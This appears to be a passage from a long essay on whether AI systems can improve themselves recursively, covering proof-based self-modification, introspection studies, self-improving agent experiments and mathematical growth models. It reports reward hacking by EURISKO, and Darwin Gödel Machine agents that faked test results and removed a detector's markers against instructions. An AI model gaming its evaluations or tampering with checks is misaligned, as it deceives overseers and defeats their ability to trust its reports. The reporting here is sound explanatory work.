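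Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that simulates itself for a limited time, evaluates the result and modifies its own code accordingly. They conjecture that a system can keep improving itself without people only if it has this ability, which they call introspection. Part of their evidence is that language models revising their own answers without external feedback soon stop improving and often get worse. They find that current models have at most "quasi-introspection".

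The theorem shows that such programs exist, but not that other kinds of program must fail, and the paper rightly presents the threshold as a conjecture about its formal model. A simpler explanation for the stalled language models is that they received no feedback on whether the revised answer was correct. Introspection would not guarantee success either. According to the same paper, even a system with a perfect model of itself would be affected by model collapse, in which models deteriorate because they train on the output of earlier models.

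### What a program cannot prove about itself or its successor

Two theorems limit how far a machine could check its redesigns by proof. One is Rice's theorem, which applies to properties of what programs compute, not of how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it (for example, answering every question on a certain list correctly), no procedure can decide correctly for every possible program whether it has the property. So there can be no universal test of whether one program is better than another at a task.

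This rules out less than it seems to, because a designer only has to judge the program it is considering, not every possible program. It can restrict itself to changes it can check, though it will then pass over some good changes that it cannot verify.

Löb's theorem creates a more specific problem for a machine that reasons by proof and builds a successor that reasons the same way. Let T be a consistent formal theory that includes arithmetic. According to the theorem, if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T also proves P. So T cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. If it could, it would prove this for 0 = 1, and would therefore prove 0 = 1, which contradicts its consistency.

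*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) works out what this means for self-modifying machines and calls the difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

1. A parent machine takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory T.
3. The parent cannot list everything the successor will do, since the successor may be more intelligent or may meet unforeseen situations. It knows only that the successor will have a proof in T that each of its actions is safe.
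4. To approve the successor, the parent therefore has to prove in T that any action T proves to be safe really is safe.
5. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about a particular action only if it also proves that the action is safe. A guarantee covering all possible actions would require T to prove every one of them safe, including the dangerous ones.

The parent can still approve a successor that uses a sufficiently weaker theory, because a stronger theory can prove a weaker one reliable. But if every generation does this, each will reason with a weaker theory than the one before, which works against improvement.

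The obstacle applies to machines that require certainty. The short reference article *Tiling Agents* explains that "trust" here means formally proving that all the conclusions a later agent reaches will be true. People cannot prove this about their students or colleagues, so they rely on experience. A machine could do the same and accept a successor that is very probably safe. *The Loebian Obstacle and Why You Should Care* suggests considering such informal guarantees if the obstacle turns out to be unavoidable.

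Even if each machine is very likely to pass on its goals intact, small risks add up over many generations. With a 99% chance of success each time, the goals have only about a 61% chance of surviving 50 generations. The Löbian obstacle is therefore a more serious problem for preserving the machines' goals than for increasing their abilities.

Von Neumann addressed a related regress in the discussion after his lecture. An engineer can build a second machine to watch for errors in the first, but then nothing checks the second, and adding a third only moves the problem. His statistical solution was to run three machines that compare results after each operation and accept the majority result. If each machine makes one error in every 10¹⁰ operations, one machine working alone will make about 100 errors on a problem that takes 10¹² operations, while the three together will fail only about once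 in 33 million attempts. The calculation assumes that the machines err independently, so it works for random faults, but three copies of a badly designed machine would all make the same mistake.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, which may be quite poor, and a proof searcher. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward the machine can expect over its remaining lifetime. The utility function also takes computing time into account. Including the initial software in the axioms isn't circular, for the same reason that a quine can print its own source code.

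The searcher looks for two things at once. One is a program, called *switchprog*, that could rewrite any part of the software. The other is a proof of what Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

utility of running *switchprog* now > utility of leaving the software as it is.

When the searcher finds such a pair, the machine checks that it can still switch at the time the theorem refers to, then hands control to *switchprog*. The new program may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

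If the machine leaves its software as it is, the search continues and might find a better rewrite later. The theorem therefore compares the change with everything waiting might bring, not just with the machine's present performance. This is why Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal, given the utility function and the axioms, which are assumed to be consistent. The proof must also account for how the change will affect all later changes, so a single test covers what Good called learning of type II and every higher type.

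The demand for proof makes this machine extremely slow. The time needed to go through all proofs in order of length grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Schmidhuber's searcher instead runs programs that generate proofs, and gives each a share of the running time according to its initial probability. With *K* possible instructions, a program of *l* instructions has probability *K*⁻ˡ, so finding a proof that the program could produce in *f* steps may take about *f* × *K*ˡ steps. For 16 possible instructions and a program of 30 instructions, the factor *K*ˡ is 16³⁰, or about 10³⁶. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 40 billion years for that many steps.

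Schmidhuber's method is optimal in the sense that this factor stays the same however hard the problem is, but a constant factor can still make the search take far longer than the machine's lifetime. The machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, but it would first have to use the slow searcher to prove that the replacement is worthwhile.

Some changes are easy to justify. If a new version of a subroutine does the same job in half the time, the machine can show that installing it is worthwhile without calculating its exact utility. It is much harder to prove that a different way of training a neural network will be worthwhile on unseen data. The axioms would have to describe the environment in enough detail to support such a proof, and if that description is wrong, even a flawless proof guarantees nothing about the real world. The Löbian obstacle may also arise, because a rewritten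 machine that keeps the same axioms will act on proofs that the present machine cannot verify in advance.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements have no proof from the axioms, so the Gödel machine cannot adopt some real improvements. Schmidhuber argues that if a change cannot be proved useful, people cannot do much about it either. This is unconvincing, because engineers constantly adopt changes they have tested but could never prove to be improvements. Later self-improving programs inspired by the Gödel machine also rely on testing instead of proof.

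### Building without understanding

Trained neural networks are the clearest evidence that designers do not have to understand what they build. Engineers can explain only a small part of what the weights do, yet they have built better and better networks by measuring results and keeping what works.

An AI system that took over this work could do it the same way. It would read the training code, propose a change, train a new network and compare it with the old one on a set of tests. It would not have to examine its own weights, and it would not reuse them if it trained the successor from scratch. It would need to know about as much as the engineers it replaced, who did the work without understanding the weights.

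A machine's design may have no short explanation. Von Neumann raised this possibility about vision. It is easy to describe how an organism might recognise a triangle with straight sides, but people also recognise triangles with curved sides, with gaps, or marked only by shading, and triangles are a tiny part of what we see. A full account of what makes two things look alike might take thousands or millions of volumes. He suspected that the simplest description of this ability might be the wiring of the visual brain itself. If the same is true of large neural networks, a machine can have a complete description of itself that neither it nor anyone else can make much simpler. Partial explanations would still be possible and might be very useful.

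### Can language models detect their own internal states?

A machine might be able to learn about itself through some direct access to its own processing, which an outside engineer lacks. Asking a language model whether it has such access is a poor test, because models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts and can produce similar descriptions whether or not these correspond to anything inside them.

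*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), an Anthropic study that first appeared in 2025, avoided this problem by planting a known state in the network. Lindsey recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each successive layer as it processes text, for prompts such as "Tell me about dust". Subtracting the average activations for other words left a pattern representing the concept of dust. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought", added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection and named the right concept. The model also had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it could not have inferred the injection from its own output.

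Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. Anthropic's publicly released models reported no injections in 100 trials without one. The injected patterns did not simply make the model more likely to say yes, since they had no such effect on unrelated questions. But most trials failed. After an injection of "ocean", one response denied any injected thought and said that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept.

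The success rate depends heavily on the wording of the question. *Latent Introspection* (2026) removed the injection before asking about it, so the model could rely only on traces of its earlier processing. Asked a plain question, the model said "yes" with a probability of 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the prompt also explained how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability after an injection rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

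Training makes a large difference too. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined models whose weights are publicly available, mainly Google's Gemma3-27B. Before the training that turns it into an assistant, this model claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. After that training, it detected 10.8% of injections at a moderate strength, with no false alarms. The researchers suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts, so they removed the pattern of activity associated with refusing requests. Detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. The model both detected the injection and named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. The researchers also traced part of the mechanism, finding that some features of the network respond to the injection and suppress others that would produce the answer "no".

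In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that such results show introspection. A model might notice that something is odd without recognizing that the oddity is in its own activations. They therefore added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but used a prompt that told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, passed a version of Lindsey's original test, but they also often reported an injected thought in these new trials. When the researchers offered "manipulated prompt" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

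Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learn to predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, so the models may not have used any information about their activations. They conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, but they do not claim that the models lack it. They could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used. Their criticism concerns what the models detect, and it is compatible with the finding that a disturbance inside the network causes the reports. Lindsey also accepts that the experiments do not directly show that a model represents its internal state as its own.

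Newer models may well do better, but noticing an implanted word falls far short of knowing which change to training would make a system better at mathematics. Singh and colleagues cite a 2024 result closer to what a designer needs, in which a specially trained model predicted its own behaviour better than another model with the same information did. Even this is knowledge of what the system will do, not why. A machine could also learn about its design without introspection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports raising the detection rate almost sixfold by studying a network from outside, and an AI system could study a copy of itself with the same tools.

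### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful?

A machine can improve its design without knowing why the design works. Human intelligence evolved through a process that involved no understanding, and engineers improve networks that they cannot explain. The machine also does not need to prove that a change is an improvement, and for most interesting changes it probably could not. It does need access to whatever it changes, but this may be a few thousand lines of training code rather than a complete description of itself. It can run the new version and observe what it does instead of predicting most of its behavior.

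Understanding is not sufficient either. An engineer who understands a steam engine perfectly cannot make it more efficient than the laws of thermodynamics allow. A machine with a perfect understanding of its own design might likewise find that nothing better will run on the available chips. It might also know exactly what to try but lack the compute to try it.

Understanding a design does help improve it, mainly by reducing the number of experiments needed. Suppose one idea in a hundred improves a system, but a designer who knows why the system works can pick out ideas of which one in ten succeeds. That designer needs a tenth as many experiments for each improvement. When an experiment means training a large network, this could shorten a generation from most of a year to a month. Evolution could do without understanding partly because it had hundreds of millions of years. An intelligence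 explosion has to happen quickly, so it might require some understanding even though improvement alone does not. How much understanding it would need depends on the cost and speed of experiments, and on whether easy improvements run out.

The only thing an improving machine must have is a way to tell whether a change has made it better, a requirement Good stated in 1959. A proof would establish this with certainty. Tests take less work, but they show improvement only in what they measure. A new version might score higher on every test of mathematics and programming and still have acquired a different aim, which none of those tests would reveal. Someone who knew why the design worked would have a better chance of noticing the different aim.

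## What have programs that improve themselves achieved?

For about half a century, researchers have built programs that change parts of themselves and use tests to decide which changes to keep. All of them stopped improving or ran out of budget well short of an intelligence explosion. The experiments still bear on Good's argument because they show what happens when a real system repeatedly changes itself, and what limits its improvement.

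### EURISKO

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived EURISKO in 1976, after working on an earlier program called AM (Automated Mathematician). AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for altering and combining them. It arrived at numbers, multiplication and primes, but after some 200 discoveries it began to produce useless ideas, such as numbers that are both odd and even. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat had written the heuristics for sets, and they did not suit arithmetic, so he decided to build EURISKO to experiment on its own heuristics.

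EURISKO stored every concept as a record with labelled entries called slots. One slot held the concept's "Worth", a score from 0 to 1,000 that rose or fell with its usefulness. Heuristics were records too, so one heuristic could modify another, and the program could invent new types of slot. It also had access to the code that controlled it, but Lenat (1983) reports in *EURISKO* that changes to this code "always resulted in bugs", which he attributes partly to the program's inadequate knowledge of programming.

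EURISKO became famous for winning a war game called Traveller, in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the rules by hand. EURISKO then designed fleets, simulated battles between them and looked for rules that would have favoured the winning design. It changed the designs at random at first, but the rules it found soon began to guide the changes. Most human players entered about 20 large ships with huge guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and it won the national tournament in 1981.

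The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982. This second win is the better evidence of self-improvement. The final rules came out about a week before the tournament, and Lenat told Johnson that in the first year EURISKO could not have found a winning fleet that quickly. But by 1982 the program had general heuristics that still applied, such as favouring designs that are nearly, but not quite, extreme. Experience had improved its search method as well as its fleets, which Good called type II learning.

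Lenat had a large part in these victories. Every morning he went through the night's results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He credited himself with 60% of the wins and EURISKO with 40%. The program's discoveries were mostly loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced its size to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO put 101 people on ships that needed only 99. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

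EURISKO also found loopholes in its own scoring. One new heuristic quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat found that after other heuristics made valuable conjectures, it added its name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO could have modified an ordinary safeguard too, so he finally put a small amount of code where the rest of the program could not change it.

### Why EURISKO stalled

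The program did well in designing fleets and three-dimensional computer chips, two fields that people had hardly explored. In mathematics, it ran for 500 hours and produced about 200 interesting concepts, but no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory.

In 1983 Lenat explained this by the way a program represents what it knows. AM defined each concept with a short piece of code in the programming language LISP. When a definition is two lines long, a small change often produces another meaningful concept. Replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets, for instance, gives a list of lists. But AM built new concepts out of old ones, so its definitions grew to half a page, and at that length most changes produced nonsense. Changes to heuristics were even less likely to produce something meaningful, because some heuristics started out more than a page long.

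Lenat therefore split the heuristics into many specialised slots. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the same simple changes began to work again. To keep improving, the program would have had to invent suitable new slots as its knowledge grew. It did so only rarely, and the redesign that had restored progress was largely Lenat's own work.

Lenat was still optimistic in 1983, but *Lenat's creativity* (1993) reports that he later decided AM and EURISKO had failed as creative discovery systems. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, he wrote that the main bottleneck was the lack of a large store of common-sense knowledge. By then he was building one by hand in a project called Cyc.

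Hall points out that genetic programming, which evolves code through mutation and selection, stalled at the same limit on complexity as EURISKO. He also notes that, by the same reasoning, biological evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it did not, there must be some way to represent a complex design so that small changes remain useful.

Language models have removed much of the obstacle that Lenat described, so a program built around one can start where EURISKO got stuck. They have learned a great deal of general knowledge and millions of programs, so they can make a purposeful change to a long file and usually leave it working. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes an early system that used models trained on code in this way, as "intelligent mutation operators".

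### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the Gödel machine's demand for proof with tests. Their system improves a coding agent, which can rewrite the software around its language model, including its tools, instructions and the order of its steps. The agent cannot change the model's weights, the tests, or the procedure that chooses which agent produces the next version.

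The starting agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round then went as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scores raise an agent's chances and existing offspring lower them, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes this feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
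4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best candidates on one of the benchmarks go on to another 140.
5. Every agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The archive is meant to keep the search from getting stuck. In the main run, two of the best agent's ancestors did worse than their own parents. A system that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

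After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a test made up of real bug reports from software projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent had scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search. Part of the difference between 38% and 30.7% is probably luck, because the highest scorer out of dozens of agents tends to be one that was lucky on those tasks. The SWE-bench result comes from a subset of tasks and may be somewhat inflated for the same reason.

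Zhang and colleagues also ran two controls. In one, the original agent, rather than its improved successors, made all the modifications. Scores rose early and then levelled off. This is the study's best evidence that the self-improvement loop matters, since agents that had become better at coding also produced better successors. In the other control, they removed the archive, and a bad modification then held back everything after it.

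The new software also helped models that had played no part in the search, though the size of the gain depended heavily on the model and the task. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose only from 23% to 33%. An agent evolved on SWE-bench doubled the starting score on Polyglot, but one evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

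The changes the system made to itself were also fairly ordinary. It learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace a particular piece of text, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. The resulting agent was about as good as the best human-designed open-source agent whose score the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, but worse than the best commercial ones. One run took two weeks and a lot of paid model use. The researchers stopped after 80 rounds, so nobody knows whether the scores would have kept rising.

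Like EURISKO, the system sometimes exploited the measure used to score it. Sakana AI, a company that took part in the research, described agents that claimed to have run tests when they had not. The made-up results then appeared in the agents' records, and the agents treated them as evidence that their code worked. The researchers tried using the system to fix this by scoring agents on how rarely they invented results. One agent achieved a perfect score without solving the problem. It removed the markers that the detector relied on, against its instructions.

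Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping part of such a system unmodifiable so that it can evaluate the rest and stop it if necessary. Lenat did something similar forty years earlier. Keeping that part fixed protects the evaluation code from tampering, but it does not help if the measure is poor. The Traveller rules, for example, were a poor model of naval warfare.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves programs that users give it but does not rewrite itself. Some of those programs help train and run the models AlphaEvolve depends on.

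The user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores proposed solutions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how a language model then alters some of the better programs found so far. The evaluator scores the new versions, the good ones join the population of programs, and the cycle repeats. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system may preserve variety by keeping several separate populations or the best program of each type.

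*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, chip design and matrix multiplication among AlphaEvolve's uses. Google DeepMind announced that a new AlphaEvolve rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also reported that AlphaEvolve sped up an important matrix-multiplication routine by 23%, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Gemini models generate AlphaEvolve's proposals, so the faster training creates a weak feedback loop.

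The two training figures show why it is weak. A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so if this saves 1% of total training time, the routine took up only about a twentieth of it. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. At the 2.5-fold yearly gain that Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a 1% saving equals roughly four days of normal progress. That saving is worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but changing the pace of research would take many more improvements like it.

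The loop also needs people. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics and spent many months working out how to specify their problems. They discovered some constraints only when the system returned invalid solutions. AlphaEvolve needs a goal that a program can score, and turning a research question into such a goal can be much of the work.

The method does not depend on Google's own models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

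### Other self-improving agents

Other systems have avoided two of the Darwin Gödel Machine's restrictions. One was its fixed way of choosing parents, which assumed that an agent that is good at programming tasks will also be good at producing better agents. The two dips in its best line of descent suggest that this is not always true. The later Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by a measure of an agent's whole clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. It can therefore favor an agent with a mediocre score whose descendants do well.

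The other restriction was that agents could not change the overall improvement procedure. Gödel Agent, which predates the Darwin Gödel Machine, and Hyperagents, from 2026, both made this procedure editable. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that they achieved gains in several domains and calls them "fully open-ended". That term describes what the systems are allowed to change, but does not establish that they will keep improving. EURISKO could also edit its control code, but never did so successfully. Gödel Agent and Hyperagents have the great advantage that language models can program, but we still need evidence from long runs.

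*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* also covers Live-SWE-Agent (2025), which changes its tools while working on a task. This shortens the generation time from hours to minutes or less, since the agent does not have to run a set of benchmark tasks after every change. But the agent also adopts a tool with much less evidence that the tool helps in general.

### Anthropic's training-code task

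All these systems mainly improve software that surrounds a model or runs underneath it. A test at Anthropic comes closer to model training. Whenever the company releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that passes the same correctness checks as the original. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3-fold in May 2025. Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-fold speed-up.

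At the rate Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a real 52-fold gain in training efficiency would equal more than four years of progress. Anthropic warns against reading the result that way. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and companies have already optimised the code for their largest training runs. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same code, and it shows a large increase in skill within a year. The comparison with people is less clear, since a researcher who reaches a fourfold speed-up in a day might get much further in a month.

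The task also leaves out most of what researchers do. Anthropic chose the goal and the measure of success in advance, so the model did not have to decide what to pursue. The experiments were small and quick, whereas a frontier training run can take months. The correctness checks require the new code to do the same job as the old code, so a model scores higher by speeding up training, not by making the trained model more capable. The speedup rose from 3 times to 52 times because Anthropic developed new models, not because the faster code that one Claude model wrote for the test produced the next.

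### Better software, cheaper training or a better model

A system can improve the software around a model, the code that trains a model, or the training process that determines what a model can do. The results so far are strongest for the software around a model, where a test takes hours and a failed change can be discarded with little loss. But that software can only make better use of abilities the model already has. With the same evolved software, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost twice as many SWE-bench tasks as o3-mini. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying model limits their system.

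Faster training code makes the same model cheaper to train. Developers can spend the savings on a larger model or more experiments, which can indirectly lead to greater capability. The gains must eventually shrink, however, because the chips limit how fast a given calculation can run. After that, further progress requires a different calculation, which means changing how the model learns.

Good's loop depends most on changing how a model learns, which is also the hardest kind of improvement to test. A designer has to choose the data, the network's structure and the behaviour to reward, then train a model to find out whether those choices were right. Zhang and colleagues left such changes out of their experiment because training is expensive. Trials on small models are cheaper, but they help only if the results carry over to large ones.

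In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, a group of Claude agents worked on how to train a strong model when the only available supervisor is a weaker one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents, which proposed and ran their own experiments, closed 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

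Even a clean transfer would have been only one step. To test Good's premise directly, researchers would let a model redesign its successor's training, then give the trained successor the same job. They would repeat this for several generations and measure whether the gains grow or shrink. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept the same frozen model through many generations, while Anthropic's agents improved a training method but did not build their successors.

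## When does self-improvement speed up, and when does it die out?

No experiment has yet run Good's loop for enough generations to show whether its gains grow or shrink, so most work on the question has been mathematical. The simplest case concerns the speed of computers. Suppose researchers need two years of work to double that speed, and suppose they are programs running on the computers they improve. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so they get through the next two years' worth of work in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, and so on:

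2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

After four years, the computers have doubled in speed infinitely often.

The outcome depends on the ratio *q* between one doubling time and the one before. If the first doubling takes *D* years and *q* is below 1, infinitely many doublings take a total of *D*/(1 − *q*) years. With a first doubling of two years, that is 4 years if *q* is ½ and 20 years if *q* is 0.9. If *q* is 1, growth is exponential and never reaches infinity. If *q* is above 1, progress never stops, but the doubling times grow without limit.

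Ord gives the four-year series as a toy version of a model by Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning theory. Yudkowsky used the same series in an essay excerpted in the blog post *eliezer s yudkowsky and singularity*. He calculated that computers would match the raw processing power of the human brain in 2021. In his scenario, the doublings would start once AI reached human equivalence, but a computer that powerful would do little to start them without a program that can do research.

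### The first equations

Solomonoff's own model is more detailed than the toy version. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let *c* stand for the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, and *x* for the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. *R* is the rate of spending on AI, and *a* is a constant:

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

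d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *ac*

According to the first equation, the community grows as people buy machines for it. According to the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff chose *a* so that a community of the original size would double *x* every four years. The two equations combine into one:

d*c*/d*t* = *a*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

The *c*² makes the growth explosive, because a large community that grows tenfold then expands about a hundred times as fast. *R* = 1 means that a year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as all the human computer scientists have. With that budget, *c* becomes infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of it, this takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years, which is less than five times as long as with the full budget. An exact solution gives about a tenth of a year less in each case.

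Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, and that 10,000 such machines would match the computer science community. Together they would have cost $100 billion in 1985 and, by his estimate, $100 million forty years later. If $10 million a year were spent from then on, growth would reach infinity in about 11 years. He remarked that "infinity is a bit high" and expected at least a hundredfold increase instead. He thought the machines first needed a general theory of problem solving, which might take 1 to 50 years to develop, and that this was a bigger obstacle than hardware.

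His second equation assumes that a doubling always takes the same amount of research. Thorstad's figures on Moore's law show that real chips have not behaved that way. In an afterthought, Solomonoff gave a reason to expect more growth instead of less. Human scientists exchange ideas slowly, mostly in words, while the parts of a large machine could all access one another rapidly. A machine *n* times as large might therefore do much more than *n* times as much science.

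The roboticist Hans Moravec used similar equations in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He assumed that each unit added to the world's knowledge, *W*, multiplies computer speed, *V*, by the same factor, so that *V* = e^*W*. If only people add to knowledge, and do so at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers also add to it in proportion to their speed, then d*W*/d*t* = 1 + *V*, and speed becomes infinite at a finite date.

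This model allows little warning. Computers contribute as much as people only one ordinary doubling time before speed becomes infinite, so if speed had been doubling every two years, there would be two years of warning. For a long time, a plot of computer speed would have looked like a plain exponential curve.

Moravec thought the link between knowledge and speed "surely too optimistic", because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete, and searching a larger store of knowledge takes more computation. In a 1999 exchange reproduced in Hanson's *Re: Hans Moravec*, the programmer Hal Finney raised a similar objection, expecting diminishing returns and losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. But when Moravec weakened the link so that computing power grew only as the square of knowledge, it still became infinite in finite time. With computing power directly proportional to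 knowledge, growth was merely exponential.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, studied equations in which a quantity grows at a rate equal to some power of itself, and found that the quantity becomes infinite in finite time if the power is even slightly above 1, but not if it is exactly 1. If the quantity starts at 1 and the power is (*n* + 1)/*n*, it becomes infinite at time *n*. A power of 2 gives infinity at time 1, a power of 1.2 at time 5 and a power of 1.01 at time 100. In any model of this form, a slight change in the assumptions can therefore determine whether the quantity ever becomes infinite.

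### Returns on reinvestment

An improvement compounds only if it helps to produce further improvements. In Yudkowsky's post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a man buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and plans to spend the income. After fifty years he will have spent $25,000 and still have a $10,000 bond. If he reinvested the income at the same rate, he would have about $115,000. An AI tool that makes researchers 5% more productive is like the bond whose income is spent, unless their extra work leads to a better tool.

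Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, defines the return on cognitive reinvestment as how much thinking ability a system gains by using its ability to improve itself. He introduces the idea using the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. In a chain reaction, *k* is the average number of neutrons that result from the fissions one neutron causes. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1.

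Fermi's reactor ran at *k* = 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew slowly because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that emerge late, from the decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky uses the reactor as an illustration, not as evidence about AI. He notes that an intelligent system may look for ways around an obstacle, whereas uranium does not try to push the control rods back out.

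Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns are far too small to sustain growth. Suppose a machine invests an amount of thinking *w* in improving itself and gets back only the natural logarithm of *w*. An investment of 1,000 returns about 6.908. Adding this to the original 1,000 and investing the total returns about 6.915, and further rounds add practically nothing. Even millions of such machines would do little more than one.

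In an "intelligence explosion", the returns on self-improvement are large and quick. Yudkowsky argues for this case starting from evolution, which did not need exponentially more time to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans than to reach *Homo erectus*. People then made great progress without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, while an AI could do both. He admits that his summary of evolution is "incredibly oversimplified". It also concerns only how hard better brains are to produce. Selection for better brains did not get stronger as hominids became more intelligent, so the history of the brain contains no example of intelligence speeding up its own improvement.

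Yudkowsky calls the middle case an "intelligence combustion" and attributes it to the economist Robin Hanson, though he adds that Hanson has not confirmed the description. In this account, the whole world economy contributes to progress in AI, and no single machine matters much compared with billions of people. Machines do a small share of the world's intellectual work at first and take over more as they get cheaper. Growth then speeds up gradually across the economy, and no single project leaves everyone else behind.

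In 1998, Hanson's *Is a singularity just around the corner?* asked what it would take for the economy to grow as fast as computing power. Consumption per person had been doubling about every 35 years and computing power every two. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) summarizes Hanson's answer. Normally people's impatience to consume limits how much they invest. If returns became high enough, people would save a very large share of their income, and the only limit would be total wealth. Growth could then be very fast, but only if the savings rate and the investor's share of the returns fell within narrow bounds.

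Another of Hanson's models from 1998 deals with machines that can replace workers. Once they are cheap enough, the economy grows at least ten times as fast as now and doubles within months, because factories can produce machines to meet demand, whereas people take years to grow up. The model does not require the machines to be more intelligent than people, or technological progress to speed up, so it describes a different process from Good's. Not everyone would benefit, because human wages would fall along with the price of computers, and people's incomes would depend on how much capital they owned.

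Hanson modelled two million years of estimated world output as three periods of exponential growth, corresponding to hunting, farming and industry, in which the economy doubled every 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years respectively. Another jump as large as either of the earlier two would cut the doubling time to between nine and sixteen days. Sandberg adds that each changeover took less than one doubling time of the older economy, which would now mean less than about six years. Two past jumps are very little evidence for a third, but they show that an economy-wide change need not be slow.

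### The model economists now use

Economists had already studied a loop between ideas and the number of people who have them. In a model by Michael Kremer, better technology feeds more people, and more people have more ideas. The population then grows at a rate proportional to its square, as Solomonoff's community does, and becomes infinite at a finite date. World population followed such a curve quite well for a long time but departed from it after 1970. Sandberg reports one explanation, that people began to have fewer children and invest more in each. Additional wealth then led to fewer additional people than before, which weakened the loop.

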